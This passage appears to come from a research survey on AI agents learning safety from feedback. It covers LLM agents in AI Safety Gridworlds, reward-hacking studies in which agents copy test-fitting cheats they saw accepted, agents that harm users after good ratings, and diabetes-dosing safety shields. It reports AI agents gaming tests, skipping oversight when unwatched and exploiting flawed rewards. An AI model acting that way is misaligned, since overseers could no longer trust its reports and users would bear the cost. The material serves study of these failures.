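A warning marks a step as dangerous but gives no reason and no measure of severity. Five of the tests come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments in which the reward the agent sees can differ from a hidden score for what the designers want. The other five present the same problems as office or software work:

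| Gridworld | Unsafe behaviour | Text scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | Overwriting a database's structure in one step |
| Off Switch | Disabling a mechanism that can interrupt the agent | Skipping a code review that might halt a release |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | Skimming documents when no auditor is present |
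| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | Closing support tickets without resolving them |
| Whisky & Gold | Picking up an item that makes later actions random | Using a plugin that corrupts later actions |

In Side Effects, pushing the box straight down earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a short detour earns 43 on both. After one round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a rule that entering the box's square was dangerous from the north and safe from the west, then took the detour. Models generally found safe behaviour within one or two rounds, or 5 to 15 episodes by Gallego's count. In the final round, Claude's median number of warnings was zero in all five gridworlds. Neither Claude nor Gemini 3 Flash received any warnings in the text scenarios.

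This is cross-episode adaptation because the model plans each whole episode before it begins, so a warning at step 3 can't change what it does at step 4. In one set of runs, Claude received two or three warnings in the first round in four of the gridworlds. The reset then undid the damage, but it would not undo damage to a real database.

Agents can also cause harm without triggering a warning. In Absent Supervisor, crossing the forbidden tile always takes 30 points off the hidden score, but the simulator issues a warning only if the visible reward omits that penalty. An agent that crosses the tile in front of the supervisor therefore loses visible reward but gets no warning. Claude's median number of warnings in this environment was zero, but its median hidden score was 25, compared with 41 for a safe run.

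### Reflecting on reward alone

Gallego also ran the same loop without the warnings. In Boat Race, Claude started out in the safe direction, with a hidden score of 20. After it rewrote its rules twice using only the reward, its hidden score fell to −10. Gallego concludes that such reflection makes agents less safe, because they use it to justify exploiting the reward.

The results support a narrower conclusion. Claude's visible reward in Boat Race fell too, from 10 to −5, so the model was not gaining from a flaw in the reward. In Side Effects, the model still pushed the box into the corner after reflecting on reward, much as models that never reflected did. In Whisky & Gold, the plugin scenario and the document review, reward alone taught both models safe behaviour because the unsafe choice also earned less reward.

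The comparison is also weak because the model was still told to look for safety warnings, and after every episode it was told that there had been none. It therefore had a monitor that missed everything, which may be worse than no monitor. Gallego suspects that missed warnings do more harm than false ones, but did not test a monitor that misses only some warnings.

### False alarms

In a further test, Gallego added spurious warnings. When half of the harmless steps triggered one, the hidden score was 15 percent lower on average than with accurate warnings. The model can handle this many false alarms because it compares episodes. A dangerous step triggers a warning every time, while a harmless step repeated in three episodes triggers a warning in all three only one time in eight. An agent that sees each step once, in a single episode, can't make this comparison, so with a signal this noisy,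 waiting for several episodes can be better than reacting at once.

The false alarms affected some gridworlds much more than others. They had no effect in Off Switch or Whisky & Gold, but the score fell by 59 percent in Absent Supervisor and by 19 percent in Side Effects. In these last two of the five gridworlds, the agent scored no better than an unsafe one. Its score in Absent Supervisor fell to 17, the score for taking the forbidden shortcut. Gallego describes the behaviour in Side Effects as partially safe, but the score there fell from 43 to 35, which is exactly what an agent gets for pushing the box into the corner.

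In Boat Race, the final score dropped from 20 to −10 with false alarms on only 5 percent of harmless steps, but it recovered at higher false-alarm rates. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model, while many lead it to distrust single warnings. With so few runs, the drop may also be due to chance.

### Learning to cheat from context

Flawed feedback can mislead an agent even when its instructions are correct. In in-context reward hacking, a model exploits such feedback while its weights stay fixed. *COBALT* (2026) reports that recent language models still do this when they revise code in response to incorrect tests, and that training on examples with incorrect tests only partly helps.

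Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran controlled experiments on the problem. Each agent received a programming task in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. In one experiment, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. For the control group, the record contained no accepted cheats. Each group had 78 agents, and the table shows the share that cheated:

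| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Within each row, the weights and the rule against cheating were the same, so the record must have caused the difference. These agents were learning from other agents' experience. Vaid tested something closer to learning from one's own experience by presenting an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents then cheated. All 84 cheated when the record attributed the same cheat to a teammate. But the agents in the first group had not found the cheat themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would discover a cheat and then repeat it.

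The agents learned only partly from approval. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the approval reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. Most agents still cheated, probably because the record also contained code that worked.

The habit of cheating lasted about as long as the context. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the control group. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Memory that carries over between tasks can preserve bad lessons as well as help an agent avoid known hazards.

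Not every model started cheating when it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. All of these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a similar effect with more direct consequences for users. They gave models invented histories of actions and feedback in sales, service, medicine and finance, then a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models did what had scored well before, at the expense of users or the business they served. For example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings offered refunds that nobody had asked for. Without the histories, the models never behaved this way.

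Accurate feedback can also teach a bad habit if it comes from easier tasks. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a model could solve mathematics problems with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7, or by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

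Han and colleagues trained one version of the model Qwen3-4B to use the tool. With no history, it used the tool on 57 percent of hard problems and solved 59 percent of them correctly. With five easy problems in its history, it used the tool on 17 percent of hard problems and solved 45 percent correctly. The feedback on the easy problems was correct, but it was a poor guide to the hard ones. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the longer context, since the study didn't include a comparison with an equally long history about something else.

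### Policies that were safe for one patient

An agent can also learn correctly in training and then face a task where what it learned doesn't apply. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this with simulated diabetes patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The agent reads a patient's glucose sensor and recommends insulin doses and meals. Patients differ in hidden ways, such as how strongly they respond to insulin, so a dose that is safe for one may push another's blood glucose dangerously low.

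The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, with separate policies for three age groups and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment. They trained each policy on a single patient, then tested it for seven simulated days on that patient and on nine others. The targets were to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) more than 80 percent of the time and to keep a risk index, which rises when glucose is too low or too high, below 5.

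On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on average. On the new patients, all seven missed both. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, to between 74 and 78 percent, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth had already failed on its training patients. Two of the algorithms in the comparison appeared in the Safety Gym experiments:

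| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |

This is a failure of safety built in before the task. The policies were small networks that responded to current readings and a few summaries of recent meals and doses, and they had no way to learn how a new patient differed. Training on one patient is also an extreme case, chosen because data on real patients are scarce. Training on several would probably have narrowed the gap.

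Their remedy is a shield that adapts to the patient. It predicts glucose two hours ahead in much the same way as the function encoder predicted a robot's movements, by fitting coefficients to the patient's recent history. It then makes the policy less likely to choose doses or meals that would take glucose too low or too high. For PPO-Lagrangian, it brought the averages for new patients back within both limits:

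| Patients | Time in range, no shield → shield | Risk index, no shield → shield |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 77.5% → 85.6% | 5.8 → 4.0 |
| Type 2 with an insulin pump | 78.8% → 93.0% | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Type 2 without a pump | 77.3% → 81.8% | 6.0 → 4.9 |

Some other policies stayed outside the limits. The shield helped least when the original policy was poor, because it can only reweight the actions the policy proposes.

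It is unclear how much adaptation contributed to these gains, because the shield also contains fixed rules, such as discouraging large insulin doses when glucose is normal and recommending carbohydrates when it falls below 60. Fitting the predictor to each patient reduced its average error by only 1 to 10 percent compared with using the same coefficients for everyone with that type of diabetes. Kwon, Lamp and Feng did not test the shield with those shared coefficients, a comparison that would have directly measured the safety benefit of personalization.

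### Confidence in the wrong task

An agent that infers its task can still go wrong if its training never included the true one. Bayes' rule divides the agent's belief among the tasks it knows about. If all of them are wrong, the belief shifts towards whichever one best fits the observations.

Suppose the delivery robot has trained only in the two-lane corridor, with the same jolt rates as before (90 percent on glass, 10 percent on bare floor). Someone now lays a thin mat over the glass in the left lane. The robot still breaks glass with every step there, but it feels a jolt only 30 percent of the time. If it starts with equal beliefs and stays in the left lane, then after $n$ steps and $j$ jolts its odds are

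$$\frac{P(\text{glass on the left})}{P(\text{glass on the right})}=\Big(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\Big)^{j}\Big(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\Big)^{n-j}=9^{\,2j-n}.$$

After 10 steps and 3 jolts, the odds are 1 to 6,561, so the robot assigns a 99.98 percent probability to the left lane being safe. That probability rises the longer the robot drives over the glass.

A designer could give the robot a third possibility, "something else", under which every jolt rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The last column assumes a starting probability of 1 percent for this option, with the rest split equally between the two lanes:

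| Steps in the left lane | Jolts | Belief that the left lane is safe, two known tasks | Belief in "something else", if included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 99.98% | 3% |
| 30 | 9 | Over 99.99% | 29% |
| 50 | 15 | Over 99.99% | 88% |

The extra option corrects the mistake, but only after dozens of harmful steps. A higher starting probability would correct it sooner but would also cause more needless caution in ordinary corridors.

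A network that adapts from its history may fail in the same way, because its training never rewarded it for recognizing an unfamiliar task. Moeini and colleagues' edge layouts don't test this, since they appeared in training, though rarely. The closest evidence is from Hu's simulated car, which usually failed when it had ruled out the movement the person then made.

### What the remedies require

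A separate cost signal, calibrated uncertainty and cautious defaults might prevent many of these failures, but each depends on something that a new task may not provide.

A separate cost signal needs someone or something that can recognize harm. Gallego's simulator generates its warnings from the hidden score. Gallego answers the objection that anyone who knows the hidden score could write the safety rules by arguing that recognizing harm is easier than explaining it. For example, a reviewer can see that pushing the box was a mistake without working out that the direction of approach matters.

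The agent also has to give the signal enough weight. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate warned the others about the faulty test and the rule against cheating. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent cheated when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. A warning may therefore come too late if the action has already been rewarded.

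A model may be able to repair a flaw in its written instructions. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models at first exploited flawed instructions 50 to 70 percent of the time, and that letting them revise the instructions typically reduced the problem by more than 90 percent. This only works if the flaw is visible in the text, so it would not help with a missing cost signal.

An agent's uncertainty is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration requires prediction errors from conditions like the present ones, as do the conformal margins in adaptive shields. The diabetes shield's guarantee has a similar requirement. Let $\varepsilon$ be a safety margin, and suppose the predictor has at most a probability $\alpha$ of overestimating glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ at any point in the next two hours. If the shield allows only actions whose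 predicted glucose stays at least $\varepsilon$ above the danger level, each allowed action has at most a probability $\alpha$ of taking glucose below that level in those two hours.

The shield uses a danger level of 70 mg/dL and a margin of 10. But on an unseen test set, the predictor's average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. For those children, overestimates of more than 10 are probably common, so the guarantee would offer little protection. Kwon, Lamp and Feng also note that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and they leave an explicit measure of the model's uncertainty to future work.

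A cautious default needs an action that is safe when the agent doesn't know its task. Vaid's agents had one, since they could always stop and report the faulty test. The delivery robot can stand still if nothing is coming towards it. Glucose control has no such neutral action. The researchers also tested a simpler, fixed-rule shield that suspended insulin whenever glucose was below 100 and falling. In type 1 patients treated by PPO-Lagrangian, it reduced the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 percent but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0 to 14.2 percent. The average risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4, so these patients were worse off with the cautious rules than with no shield.
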